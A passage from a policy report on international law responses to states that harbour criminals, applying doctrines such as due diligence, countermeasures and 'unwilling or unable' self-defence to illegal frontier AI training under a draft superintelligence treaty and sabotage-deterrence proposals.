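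A state therefore can't avoid responsibility for its own forces by saying that it could not control them. If Myanmar's law made the Karen militia at Shwe Kokko part of the armed forces, Myanmar could be responsible for what the militia's troops did on duty, even if the generals had little influence over them. The argument is weaker for the period after March 2024, when the militia distanced itself from the government. Laos would similarly be responsible for the actions of the private police in the Golden Triangle zone if Lao law gave them police powers.

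The conduct of ordinary criminals counts as a state's only if they act on its instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state later adopts what they did. If the British account of Evil Corp is right, Russian intelligence services ordered the gang to attack NATO allies, and Russia is responsible for those attacks but not for the gang's other crimes.

If the host state gave the group no instructions, the victim state has to prove control, and international courts have disagreed about how much it must prove. The United States had financed, trained and armed the contras, a rebel group. In its 1986 Nicaragua judgment, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held that the contras' crimes were not American acts, because the United States did not have "effective control" of the operations in which the rebels committed them. A state has effective control if it can determine how an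 operation starts, how the group carries it out and when it ends. The court also held that the United States had acted unlawfully by arming and training the contras, so a state can be responsible for helping a group without being responsible for everything the group does.

In 1999 the appeals judges of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a looser test, "overall control", in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb, to decide whether Yugoslavia controlled the Bosnian Serb forces. The test applies only to organised groups. The state must give the group money, training, equipment or operational support, and also help organise, coordinate or plan its operations. In 2007 the ICJ declined to use this test for state responsibility, and Brazil, the Netherlands and Norway have expressly followed the stricter test for cyber operations.

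A government that leaves criminals alone meets neither test, because it does not direct their operations or help plan them. Chatham House, a British think tank, adds that gentle encouragement from a distance is not enough. An attack could therefore be "state-encouraged" on Healey's spectrum without legally being the state's act. Chatham House thinks Russian gangs such as LockBit would be unlikely to meet the legal threshold. Even the official who allegedly told Conti about a police case was helping the gang without taking part in its attacks.

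States rarely adopt private acts as their own after the fact. After students seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran's leader, Ayatollah Khomeini, approved the occupation and decided to prolong it. The ICJ held that this made the occupation an act of the Iranian state. Praise alone is not enough. In 2017 Vladimir Putin spoke of the "theoretical possibility" that patriotic hackers had interfered in American elections, and Chatham House thinks such comments would probably not count as adoption.

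### The duty not to shelter harm

A host state that has not committed or adopted the crime may still have broken a duty of due diligence. The leading case is the ICJ's Corfu Channel judgment of 1949. Two British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters, and the court could not establish who laid them. The court inferred that Albania must have known about the mines because it watched the strait closely, yet Albania had not warned the ships. The court held Albania responsible because no state may knowingly let anyone use its land or waters to violate another country's rights.

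In the same judgment, the court also found that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty by later sweeping the strait for mines without Albania's permission. It rejected Britain's argument that it needed the evidence. One state's failure to do its duty therefore does not automatically allow another state to enter its territory and act in its place.

CCDCOE breaks the duty into six conditions, all of which a victim state must prove:

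- the act is contrary to the victim state's rights;
- it comes from or through territory that the host controls;
- it would have been unlawful if the host had done it;
- it has serious consequences for the victim state;
- the host knew about it, or should have known;
- the host could have acted but did not take all feasible measures.

The specific tip-offs discussed earlier would help meet the knowledge condition. Without a tip, the victim state has to show that the host should have known, and governments still disagree about whether that is enough. This would be easier to show for a compound of 30,000 people than for hackers in a flat.

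The last condition protects a host state that is unable to act. Chatham House explains that due diligence is an obligation of conduct, not result, and that what a state must do depends on its capacity. A government that investigates and asks for help but still fails to stop the harm may have done everything the law requires.

The law is less clear about a host that keeps itself weak. Byman would call such a host complicit, but governments disagree about whether due diligence requires a state to prepare for harm in advance or only to respond with the means it has. CCDCOE says there is no duty of prevention. On that view, a state that never trained investigators might escape responsibility for the first attack. Its excuse would be weaker if it refused offers of training or a joint investigation, because even a poor government can often accept help.

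Fraud that takes a person's savings may not violate the rights of that person's government, unlike attacks on courts and hospitals, which interfere with institutions a foreign state has a right to run. Treaties may be a better basis for a complaint about scam compounds. For example, the UN convention against transnational organised crime requires its members to actively suppress such crime.

Governments also disagree about whether due diligence is legally binding in cyberspace. The United States, Britain, Canada, Israel and New Zealand do not accept that it is part of customary international law, which binds states without a treaty. CCDCOE lists all of these except the United States as treating it as a voluntary norm. Most states that have published a position say it is binding, including Australia, France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands, and so do the European Union and the African Union.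 The states that do not accept the duty include some of those that ransomware gangs attack most. They can still criticise Russia for sheltering the gangs, but they can't easily accuse it of breaking a legal duty they don't recognise.

The duty has firmer support for physical activity, such as laying mines in a strait, though Chatham House notes that lawyers still debate its general status.

### Retorsion, countermeasures and necessity

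Retorsion consists of unfriendly but lawful acts, so a state can use it even if the host has not broken international law. It can expel diplomats, refuse visas, stop voluntary aid or limit trade. It must still respect its own treaties, so a trade embargo that broke a trade agreement would need another justification. The United States did not have to prove that Cambodia had broken international law before it sanctioned Prince Group.

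A victim state can take countermeasures only if the host state has broken international law. Countermeasures are otherwise unlawful acts, short of force, meant to make the host comply. For example, the victim state might freeze the host government's assets or disable servers in the host's territory. It must first call on the host to comply, then announce the measure and offer to negotiate, unless its rights need urgent protection. The measure must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible. The victim state can't use it as punishment and must end it when the host complies.

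A state that takes countermeasures on weak evidence risks breaking the law itself, because the countermeasures are unlawful if the host turns out to have done nothing wrong. International courts tend to require clear and convincing evidence, and empty rooms and unexplained delays may not meet that standard.

France and Switzerland say that a breach of due diligence can justify countermeasures. Lawyers disagree about whether the victim state may then act directly against the criminals or only against the host, and about whether other countries may join in. Estonia thinks they can join, which would help small states without strong cyber forces. France rejects the idea, and Canada sees too little support for it in practice.

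A state can plead necessity even against a host that has done nothing wrong. The plea excuses a state for breaking an obligation when that is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger. The state must not have contributed substantially to the danger, and its action must not seriously harm another state's essential interests. A government might plead necessity if it disabled a foreign server to restore power to its hospitals. But the plea fails if backups or a request to the host would have worked, and it ends when the danger does. Necessity is a very doubtful basis for military force, because lawyers often describe the ban on force as a rule that no state may depart from.

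### Consent and the Security Council

A host state can make most foreign action on its territory lawful by consenting to it. Foreign police can then make arrests there, and foreign soldiers can take part in a raid. The host need not have broken international law first, so consent is the obvious route when it is willing to act but lacks the means or control. The consent must come from somebody entitled to give it. A militia leader in Myanmar cannot consent on the state's behalf, even if he lets foreign soldiers into his compound. Foreign governments that doubt the junta's legitimacy could question its consent too.

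A host state can also later deny that it made an informal agreement. President Wilson sent troops into Mexico to pursue the bandit Pancho Villa. His government said it was acting under an agreement with Mexico's de facto leader, Venustiano Carranza, but Carranza later denied that the agreement existed.

Even clear consent has limits. Crootof (2026) argues in *Consent is Not Enough for U.S. Military Activities in Latin America* that a state should not be able to approve force it could not lawfully use itself. On this view, a government that is not allowed to bomb criminal suspects in its own cities can't invite a foreign air force to do so. The Protective Actions in MIRI's draft raise a similar question about consent that a state gives in advance by treaty.

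The UN Security Council can act without the host's consent and without finding that it broke the law. It must identify a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression before it can impose sanctions or authorise force. It can also condemn a state for letting criminals work from its territory. But any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution, so Russia and China can block action against themselves or their neighbours. In 2022 they vetoed an American draft that described North Korean hacking in detail and would have strengthened sanctions. According to Chatham House, the council has never adopted a resolution specifically about malicious cyber operations.

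### Self-defence and ordinary crime

A state may use force in self-defence only against an armed attack. In the Nicaragua case, the ICJ reserved that term for the gravest uses of force, judged by their "scale and effects". A cyber operation could qualify if it killed or seriously injured a number of people or destroyed a lot of property, but theft, fraud and most ransomware fall below that threshold. The United States, unlike most countries, claims a right of self-defence against any unlawful use of force, but even this broader right does not cover ordinary crime.

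The United States has nevertheless used military force against alleged drug traffickers. In the year from September 2025, American forces reportedly attacked 68 vessels outside any country's territorial waters and killed at least 223 people. It calls this national self-defence. Saul (2026), the UN's independent expert on human rights and counterterrorism, rejects that argument in *Killing "narco-terrorists" at sea* and describes the attacks as serial extrajudicial killings. His conclusions do not bind governments, but the legal problem he identifies would be worse on land, where an attack would also violate the host's sovereignty.

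### The unwilling or unable doctrine

Supporters of the unwilling or unable doctrine say that when an armed group carries out an armed attack from another state's territory, the victim state may use force against the group there if the host will not or cannot stop it. Blum and Goldberg (2022) explain in *The Unable or Unwilling Doctrine* that opponents say the doctrine has no place in existing law.

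*Unwilling or Unable* (Deeks, 2012) traces the test in its title to the law of neutrality, under which a country at war could attack enemy troops in a neutral state if that state failed to remove them. Governments had applied the test to armed groups without explaining what "unwilling" or "unable" meant. Deeks studied two centuries of cases and proposed six factors that a victim state should consider before it acts.

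| Factor | What the victim state should do | Deeks's illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Consent or cooperation | Seek permission or joint action first | In 1877 the US Secretary of War told the army to invite Mexican help against cross-border raiders |
| The threat | Weigh the group's size, skill and leaders, and how soon it may attack again | The FARC, a Colombian rebel group, had about 10,000 members and made 349 attacks in 2007 |
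| Request and time | Ask the host to act and give it reasonable time | Before the 1998 American missile strikes, Washington repeatedly asked Sudan and the Taliban to act |
| Control and capacity | Assess fairly what the host controls and can do | In 1970 North Vietnamese troops had driven Cambodian officials out of border areas |
| The host's plan | Judge it in good faith and accept it in cases of doubt | Bulgaria offers to send police against 1,000 rebels, but Macedonia thinks only an army could stop them (hypothetical) |
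| Past dealings | Consider how the host answered earlier requests | Britain had complained to the United States before its forces burned the *Caroline*, a rebel supply ship, in 1837 |

A victim state may skip asking the host to act if it has very strong reasons to think the host would warn the group. The United States apparently did so before its 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden in Pakistan. A host that cannot yet stop the group but is becoming more capable deserves more patience. Russia bombed Chechen rebels in Georgia in 2002 even though American trainers had begun to strengthen Georgia's forces. Deeks suggests the training may be one reason other governments condemned the bombing.

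Deeks applies the factors to Colombia's 2008 bombing of a FARC camp just inside Ecuador. Colombia claimed self-defence, and Ecuador said that Colombia should have asked permission. Deeks thinks clearer rules would have made Colombia examine the facts more systematically, and might have prompted Ecuador to act against the group sooner. Colombia might still have bombed the camp. The FARC also reportedly earned at least $500 million a year from drugs, but Colombia based its claim on the FARC's killings, not its income.

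Chachko and Deeks (2016), in *Which States Support the 'Unwilling and Unable' Test?*, counted ten states that had explicitly endorsed the test: the United States, Britain, Germany, the Netherlands, the Czech Republic, Canada, Australia, Russia, Turkey and Israel. They thought Belgium, Iran and South Africa had endorsed it implicitly, and classed many others, including France, India and several Arab states, as ambiguous. Syria, Venezuela, Ecuador, Cuba, Brazil and Mexico objected.

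The count tends to overstate support for the doctrine, because it records the closest each state ever came to endorsing it, even if that state criticised others for relying on it. Several of the endorsements concerned the campaign against Islamic State in Syria. In its letter to the Security Council, for example, Germany referred only to the part of Syria that the government did not control.

Critics argue that this is too little support to make law. The journal article *Unwilling or unable test* traces the theory behind the test to Israeli and American claims in the 1980s that few other states accepted. Deeks's 2012 article cited only two states that officially endorsed the test for armed groups, according to *The Absence of Practice Supporting the "Unwilling or Unable" Test* (2015), a post on the law blog Opinio Juris. Another Opinio Juris post, *Do Attacks on ISIS in Syria Justify the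 "Unwilling or Unable" Test?* (2014), adds that the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of about 120 mostly developing countries, has consistently rejected the test. The 2016 count weakens the objection that few states support the test, but ten states are still a small minority.

Obregón Fernández also objects that the doctrine is ambiguous and arbitrary, and that it reflects an attempt to promote hegemonic international law. Deeks partly concedes the point about power. The six factors come largely from what victim states said to justify themselves, so they favour states strong enough to use force abroad. The victim state also decides for itself whether the host has failed.

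Another objection, reported by Just Security, is that the American position leaves unclear what happens to the host state's rights when the target of the bombing is someone else on its territory. A state normally has a right not to be bombed and a right to defend itself if it is.

Ohlin (2022) thinks force against an unwilling host can be justified because the host is partly to blame for the threat. An unable host is not to blame, so the same justification can't cover it. In that case two innocent states might have equal rights against each other, and the law might favour neither. Ruys (2019), in *Unable or Unwilling*, in effect argues that force against a group on a blameless host's soil is not fundamentally incompatible with the rules on state responsibility, which already excuse some acts against innocent states, as in cases of necessity. The comparison is helpful but limited, because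 necessity does not permit serious harm to another state's essential interests, and an air strike on its territory would be hard to fit within that limit.

The doctrine is therefore more persuasive when the host state is complicit than when it is incapable, though many states do not accept it in either case. It also requires an armed attack, so it would not have justified the Thai soldiers' entry into a Cambodian scam compound if their only aim had been to stop fraud.

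### Afghanistan and Somalia

The American attack on Afghanistan in 2001 is the best-known use of force against a complicit host. Al-Qaeda, which was based there, had just killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States. President Bush demanded that the Taliban, who ruled most of the country, hand over al-Qaeda's leaders. They refused, and American bombing began in October. Chachko and Deeks report that John Bellinger, a later State Department legal adviser, argued that force against the Taliban was justified because they had let al-Qaeda plan and train in Afghanistan and were unwilling to stop it. This is the American government's own account. The Security Council had recognised the right of self-defence after the attacks, but it did not expressly authorise the war.

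Somalia's transitional government was too weak to stop pirates from seizing merchant ships from bases on its coast, and it asked for help. Any state may arrest pirates on the high seas, but foreign states needed permission to act in Somali waters or on Somali land. In June 2008 the Security Council let states that cooperated with the government enter Somali waters and use force against pirates there. In December it extended this permission to operations on land. In the June resolution, the Council recorded the government's consent and stated that the resolution did not create new customary law.

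European forces used that permission in May 2012 to attack a pirate base on the shore. Piracy fell sharply after 2011, though armed guards on merchant ships probably helped as much as the navies did.

Neither Afghanistan nor Somalia is a good precedent for most criminal havens. Afghanistan applies only where criminals have carried out something like a mass killing. The Somali method is easier to apply to crime because it did not require an armed attack, but it worked only because the host government agreed and no member of the Security Council vetoed it. The Somali government agreed because it gained from the help, and there was no veto because no great power was protecting the pirates.

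### One ransomware attack, two kinds of host

CCDCOE's scenario shows how much a victim state's lawful responses depend on the host's conduct. Hackers in State B send ransomware to city governments and hospitals in State A. A court goes offline, police return to pen and paper, and surgeons postpone operations. Some patients suffer avoidable injuries, but nobody dies. The attacks stop after several weeks. State B denies involvement, praises the hackers and refuses to extradite them. CCDCOE finds no proof that State B controlled the hackers or knew about the attacks in time, and concludes that State A may use only retorsion.

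Now suppose that State B is complicit. During the first week, State A sends State B the hackers' names and address. State B's police could arrest them that day, but a senior officer warns them instead. The warning is State B's own act, though the ransomware attack still is not. Because State B now knows about serious harm to another state's courts and hospitals and has not taken an easy step to stop it, it has breached its duty of due diligence, if that duty is binding in cyberspace.

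State A could demand that State B act and, after giving notice, take countermeasures such as freezing State B's government assets. France could easily defend doing this, but Britain would have to explain why it was enforcing a duty it calls voluntary. If State B's intelligence service had ordered the attack, State A would not need to rely on due diligence, because the attack itself would probably violate State A's sovereignty. State A still could not use force, because these injuries probably do not amount to an armed attack. Once the ransomware stopped, State A could take countermeasures only to obtain compensation or a promise that the attacks would not resume.

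Suppose instead that State B is incapable. It receives the same names and opens a case at once, but the hackers are in a district that a militia controls, and police can't enter. State B asks for help. It has done what it can, so it has breached nothing and State A may not take countermeasures. Retorsion would be lawful but probably useless. The best option is for State B to consent to outside help. It could let State A's specialists disable the hackers' servers, or invite State A's police to join an operation. If State B did not reply in time, State A might plead necessity, but only while hospitals were in grave danger and nothing else would work.

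The legal position would change if the ransomware killed hundreds of patients, because it could then be an armed attack. Deeks (2013), writing about cyber conflict, would still require the host's consent or a finding that it was unwilling or unable to act before State A used force. State A might skip asking the complicit host to act, since that host had already warned the hackers once, but it would have to ask the incapable host first and consider any reasonable plan that host offered. Opponents of the "unwilling or unable" doctrine would reject force against either host without its consent, unless the Security Council had authorised the force or the attack was legally the host's own.

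| Response | Needs a prior wrong by the host? | Complicit host | Incapable host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retorsion | No | Lawful, and may change the host's mind | Lawful, but can't supply the missing means or control |
| Countermeasures | Yes | Lawful if the host ordered or adopted the crime, or breached due diligence; the second ground is disputed in cyberspace | Unlawful if the host took all feasible measures |
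| Plea of necessity | No | Only in grave and imminent danger, as the sole remedy | The same |
| Action with consent | No | Lawful, but the host is unlikely to agree or may warn the criminals | Lawful, and usually the best option |
| Security Council measures | No | Lawful, but a permanent member may veto them | Lawful, and easier to agree on if the host asks for help |
| Self-defence | Disputed; it always needs an armed attack | Strongest if the attack is legally the host's own; otherwise depends on the disputed doctrine | Depends on the disputed doctrine, and harder to justify because the host is not to blame |

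## Which responses would fit illegal AI training in a haven?

Many lawful responses to a criminal haven depend on whether the host state has done something wrong. Article XII of the draft superintelligence treaty instead lets member states take Protective Actions, from sabotage to air strikes, against banned AI development anywhere in the world, regardless of why the host state hasn't stopped it.

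### What Article XII permits

The article appears, with nearly identical core wording, in the treaty draft that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and in the appendix to the MIRI report by Scher and colleagues. A member state may act against "a State or other actor", inside or outside the treaty, if credible evidence shows that the target is doing banned work aimed at superintelligence, or is about to. The member may hack the project, seize its chips or use armed force to destroy them.

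The action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. The acting state should normally try other approaches first, such as sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It need not do so in emergencies or "time-sensitive situations", and a training run already under way could almost always count as one.

To limit abuse, other rules require the acting state to publish its targets and its conditions for stopping, and forbid it from annexing territory or using the action to change a government. In return, the other members promise not to retaliate.

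The book's draft presumes that unauthorised training above the limits aims at superintelligence, so the acting state would need evidence only of the size of the run. That presumption does not cover a hidden cluster that has not yet trained anything, so in that case the state would need some evidence of what the owners intended.

Neither version distinguishes a government that shelters the site from one that cannot reach it. The suggested first steps suit a complicit host better, because sanctions and visa bans work by changing officials' minds. The steps don't include offering the host help or asking its permission for a raid. Member states could still do both, and a state that bombed the site without asking a host that was willing to cooperate would struggle to show that force was its last resort.

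The inspection rules have a similar gap. A member must let inspectors into a suspected site within 24 hours, which a government can't do if a militia controls the road. If the treaty's Executive Council found a violation, it could order more monitoring, make the host give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions. None of these would help the government's police enter the district.

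The two versions differ mainly in who supervises the members:

| Question | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who sits on the Executive Council? | 15 states, including the Security Council's five permanent members | The United States and China at first |
| How does it approve a surprise inspection? | By majority | By consensus |
| Who certifies that the threat has ended? | A new international agency | The coalition of member states |
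| Who reviews a Protective Action? | The council, which reports to a conference of all members | The council |

In both versions, a member can act before the council reviews the action. No state has a veto in the book's council, so a majority could rule against the United States or China. In the MIRI report's version, either country could block an inspection, for example of a site run by a friendly militia. If the council also reviewed Protective Actions by consensus, either could block a ruling against itself.

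### Does self-defence justify it?

Both versions appeal to Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". They argue that the scale and speed of the threat may require pre-emptive action.

But training a model is not an armed attack, since the computation itself injures nobody. Governments that accept self-defence before an attack has begun usually require the attack to be imminent. Scher and colleagues set their limit below the level at which they expected models to be dangerous, so even by their estimate a run just over the limit would probably not meet that test. When Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981, saying that Iraq would use it to make nuclear weapons, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack.

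A supporter of Article XII could reply that what matters is the last chance to prevent the harm, which would come before or during training if nobody could stop a superintelligence once it existed. This is a serious argument, but it depends on the prediction that superintelligence would kill people, which experts dispute in a way that nobody would dispute the danger of a planned bombing. A government that doubted the danger would see a strike on its data centre as an ordinary act of aggression.

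The treaty can't settle that disagreement for states outside it, because under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. Members would agree in advance that a proper Protective Action is not aggression, but a host that never joined would keep its right to object and to defend itself. Lawyers would also dispute whether a member government could approve in advance an attack that it might oppose when it came, because the UN Charter prevails over other treaties.

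Under the MIRI report's version of the agreement, a state that withdraws remains subject to Protective Actions. Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the sanctions North Korea faced after its 2006 nuclear test, when it had already left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. But the Security Council imposed those sanctions under its own authority to bind every UN member, not under the treaty.

The other precedents include the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025, and the 1998 bombing of Iraq. They show that powerful states sometimes attack dangerous programmes, but not that the attacks were lawful. Each attack also targeted a government's own programme, whereas a criminal group might work where the government could not reach it.

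An AI ban doesn't need a clause like Article XII. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed the same limit of 10^24 FLOP without expressly authorising force. Governments would report suspected projects to the Security Council, investigate credible threats and settle disputes peacefully. They would also have to test their plans for halting a dangerous training run quickly. This avoids the legal problem but offers little if the host cannot act and the Council is deadlocked.

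### One illegal cluster, two hosts

Suppose a group has put 1,000 H100s in ten shipping containers in a militia-run zone of a state that has signed the AI ban. The chips cost about $31 million and draw 1.3 megawatts, too little for satellites to identify the site reliably. At 40% of their rated speed, they would pass 10^24 operations in 29 days. Ten days into the run, an engineer who has quit tells a foreign government where the site is, leaving 19 days before the run passes that total.

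The table shows how far the run would get if the response took as long as some of those described earlier in this report.

| Response | Time from notice | Operations completed |
|---|---|---|
| Myanmar's army handed over three members of the Ming family after China's warrants | 4 days | 4.8 × 10^23 |
| Deadline in both treaty drafts for a member to explain itself | 5 days | 5.1 × 10^23 |
| Russia refused Estonia's request for help | 49 days | 2.0 × 10^24 |
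| Cambodia arrested Chen Zhi after American and British sanctions | 84 days | 3.2 × 10^24 |

A response that took months could not stop this run from breaking the ban. It would still have some value, because a model that had just passed the limit might not be dangerous and the group would probably want to continue.

### If the host is incapable

If the host government wants the site closed but its police can't enter the zone, the foreign government should tell it about the site immediately. It would be safer to tell only a few senior people, and to start watching the roads out of the zone beforehand, because an official in the militia's pay could warn the operators, who could then truck the containers out.

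Technical help must work within days, so training the host's police would take too long. Foreign specialists could supply satellite images, trace the site's power and fuel, and advise on how to shut down the computers without destroying evidence. The MIRI Technical Governance Team recommends that richer members give lower-income countries technical assistance and share their costs. This is mainly meant to make joining affordable, but a country that already had trained inspectors and a record of imported chips would also respond faster.

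The host could cut off the electricity if the zone used the national grid. The operators would then need about 7,800 litres of diesel a day, or a road tanker every four or five days. A neighbouring country could help by stopping fuel at the border. If these measures left the chips with power for only half of each day, the remaining 19 days of training would take 38. Smugglers might still bring in enough fuel to finish the run, and the cuts could also affect homes and hospitals in the zone.

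The best use of that extra time would be to prepare a raid with the host government's consent. The host could authorise foreign troops to enter one site for a limited period, alongside its own officers. They could seize the chips, question the staff and look for copies of the model.

An air strike on the building would be quicker, but it would not destroy the model if the group had already saved a copy elsewhere. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes. A satellite link sending 20 megabits a second could upload it in about 22 hours.

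The government might still refuse a raid for fear of war with the militia, and that would not necessarily make it complicit. Outsiders could offer to pay the militia for the chips, since it probably values the site for the rent, but other militias might then learn that hosting a data centre is profitable. If every option failed, Article XII would let a member attack without the government's permission. Existing law would give the attacker very little support, because the host would have done what it could.

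### If the host is complicit

If the army could enter the zone but a minister shares the militia's income and keeps the army away, notifying the host government would warn the people protecting the site. The foreign government should prepare its other measures first, then give the host the address and a short deadline. Both treaty drafts let officials from member states search vehicles leaving a site while inspectors wait for access. Without the host's cooperation, the officials could search those vehicles only outside the country.

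Sanctions would be a good way to pressure the minister and his business partners to stop protecting the site. Cambodia's response to the Prince Group sanctions suggests that sanctions can work where the police already have access, but too slowly to stop this training run. Governments could save time by agreeing in advance that anyone who protected an illegal training site would immediately lose access to foreign banks, property and visas. A minister who knew this beforehand might refuse to let the chips in.

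Denying the host new chips would make it harder to replace or add to the 1,000 already running, but it would not stop them. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a broader rule that would bar any state without internationally certified AI regulation from importing advanced chips. This would put pressure on a complicit host, but it could also punish an incapable one that lacked the officials to enforce such regulation. The MIRI team would offer members supervised access to the coalition's computers, which would give a weak state some of the benefits of AI without sending it more chips to guard.

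The host broke its obligations by sheltering the site after signing the ban, so injured states could consider countermeasures. Within the legal limits described earlier, they could freeze the host government's money or interrupt the cluster with a cyber operation. A cyber operation would be harder if the cluster were disconnected from the internet, and it would gain little time if the operators could restart from a saved copy.

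The Security Council could require every state to cut off the site, but *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) notes that permanent members can shield their allies from sanctions. States can also break ordinary sanctions. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, proposes treating persistent violators the way North Korea is treated, but acknowledges that some countries have broken the UN sanctions against it.

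If these measures failed, a member could invoke Article XII and attack the site. The risk would depend on who was protecting the site. A corrupt minister might abandon the operators after a warning, but a government that wanted the model for itself might defend them or retaliate. If that government were Russia, the treaty's provision against reprisals would offer little protection unless Russia had signed the treaty and still respected it.

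### Do motives matter if the danger is extinction?

The strongest objection to treating the two hosts differently is that a superintelligence would be just as deadly if an innocent government had failed to stop it. Someone who believes this could see patience with an incapable host as risking everyone's life. Criminals would also have a reason to choose weak hosts if they knew other countries would give those hosts more time.

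Comparing expected deaths makes the objection look even stronger. Suppose a strike would kill 50 people, and the training run has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people on Earth. The run's expected death toll is 8,000, so the strike looks justified whoever governs the territory.

But the calculation also has to include what the strike might cause. Suppose the host has nuclear weapons, and bombing the site carries a one-in-a-thousand risk of a war that kills 100 million people. The expected number of deaths from the strike is then more than 100,000. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but they show that the host's likely reaction matters even to someone who cares only about the number of deaths.

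The host government's willingness to act also determines whether it would consent to a raid. If it would, an unauthorised strike becomes harder to justify.

Other states might also have less time to act against a project that a government supports, and they would face a greater risk of war. The government could supply electricity and help the operators move, whereas a group in a militia zone without state support has to find its own fuel, chips and guards, so it would probably expand slowly.

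The objection does succeed in one situation, when a dangerous run is nearly complete and the host cannot stop it or give useful consent in time. The host's innocence does not make the model any safer, so someone who accepts the treaty's premise would have good reason to act without permission. But the acting state should at least compensate an innocent host for the damage, and Article XII does not provide for this.

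The article would be better if it required members to notify the host, offer help and seek consent before using force. A member could skip these steps if it had good evidence that the host would warn the operators or that the training run would finish first. Members would keep the power to act in an emergency, but it would be harder for them to bomb a country that would have cooperated.

### Threatening sabotage

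A related proposal relies on the threat of sabotage and might not need a treaty. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends a plan called mutual assured AI malfunction, which Dan Hendrycks had published earlier that year with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, a co-founder of Scale AI. The reasoning is that a country with the only superintelligence could dominate all others, so its rivals would sabotage any attempt to build one before it succeeded. If every government expected this, none would gain by racing ahead.

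Under the plan, governments would tell each other which projects they would not tolerate and how they would escalate in response. Spying and cyberattacks could come before physical attacks on data centres. One trigger would be AI systems designing their successors without human researchers. Hendrycks and Khoja see sabotage in these circumstances as self-defence, because they consider the bid for dominance to be the real aggression.

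Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubt that governments could make the threat of sabotage credible. A missile launch is obvious, but AI progress is gradual and rivals may not see how far a project has advanced. The owners could also rebuild a damaged data centre or move the work elsewhere. An attack might start the war it was meant to prevent, since US nuclear policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* similarly argues that a rival's work is harder to observe than the plan allows for.

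Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can deter without an exact threshold, and that sabotage can be useful even if it only delays a project. They also report an objection from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, that a developer loses about as much by giving up a project as by having it sabotaged, so the threat adds little reason to stop. David Abecassis, who helped write the MIRI report, has made a similar criticism, though his own draft relies partly on deterrence.

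That objection is especially strong for a criminal group, which might lose its chips whether it surrendered or waited for an attack, and would have some chance of finishing the model if it waited. A complicit government has more to lose, so a threat against its interests might persuade it to close the site. An incapable government couldn't close the site even if the threat frightened it.

The plan also works best against enormous projects. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that frontier data centres are vulnerable because they need billions of dollars' worth of hardware and give off too much heat to hide easily underground. The ten containers in the example have neither weakness. Their operators could also disconnect them from the internet, which would make a cyberattack much harder. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) favours deterrence but warns that it would become dangerously unstable if projects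 could withstand sabotage and only missile threats remained.

Sabotage deterrence could even make havens more dangerous. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), security at the main AI projects would have to be strong enough to keep models from non-state groups but weak enough for rival governments to monitor and sabotage the projects. It may be impossible to leave an opening that only governments can use. Non-state groups could then steal a model and take it to a haven, where criminals could adapt it.

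### Resolution 1540 as a model

UN Security Council Resolution 1540 addresses a similar problem with less emphasis on force. The Council adopted it unanimously in April 2004, soon after the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan's network for selling nuclear technology was exposed. It aims to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state groups.

Every state must not support groups that seek these weapons. It must also pass and enforce laws against them, secure dangerous materials, and control its borders and exports. These duties bind all UN members, including those that never joined the weapons treaties, because the Council acted under its powers to protect international peace. In the resolution, the Council also invited states to help others that may need it. A committee reviews governments' reports and helps match requests for assistance with offers.

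A similar resolution on AI could require every state to outlaw unlicensed training, register large clusters, track imported chips and answer foreign tips about illegal sites by a set deadline. It would bind states that stayed outside the treaty, at least in law. It would also make complicity easier to recognise, because a government that had received a precise tip and a practical offer of help would have fewer excuses for doing nothing. That government might still have an honest reason to refuse foreign troops.

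Resolution 1540 imposes compulsory duties on states but leaves help in meeting them voluntary, an imbalance that an AI version should avoid. The book's treaty draft has the same weakness, since it lets members decide whether to fund capacity-building, and the activities it lists do not include policing. An AI resolution would be fairer and more useful with a guaranteed fund for chip registers, inspectors and emergency raids.

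A similar resolution on frontier AI would also have to work faster than Resolution 1540. More than twenty years after the Security Council adopted 1540, many states still have gaps in their controls, and the resolution does not authorise force against them. Governments broadly agreed in 2004 that terrorists should not have weapons of mass destruction, but some still objected to fifteen Council members making rules for the whole world. There is no comparable agreement about frontier AI, and any permanent member could veto a resolution on it.

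The incapable host in the example would benefit most. It could already have a record of the missing chips, a contact for foreign investigators and a standing arrangement for a joint raid, which could save much of the 19 days. The complicit minister could have signed the same laws and ignored them, so outsiders would still need sanctions or other pressure to make him let the police in.
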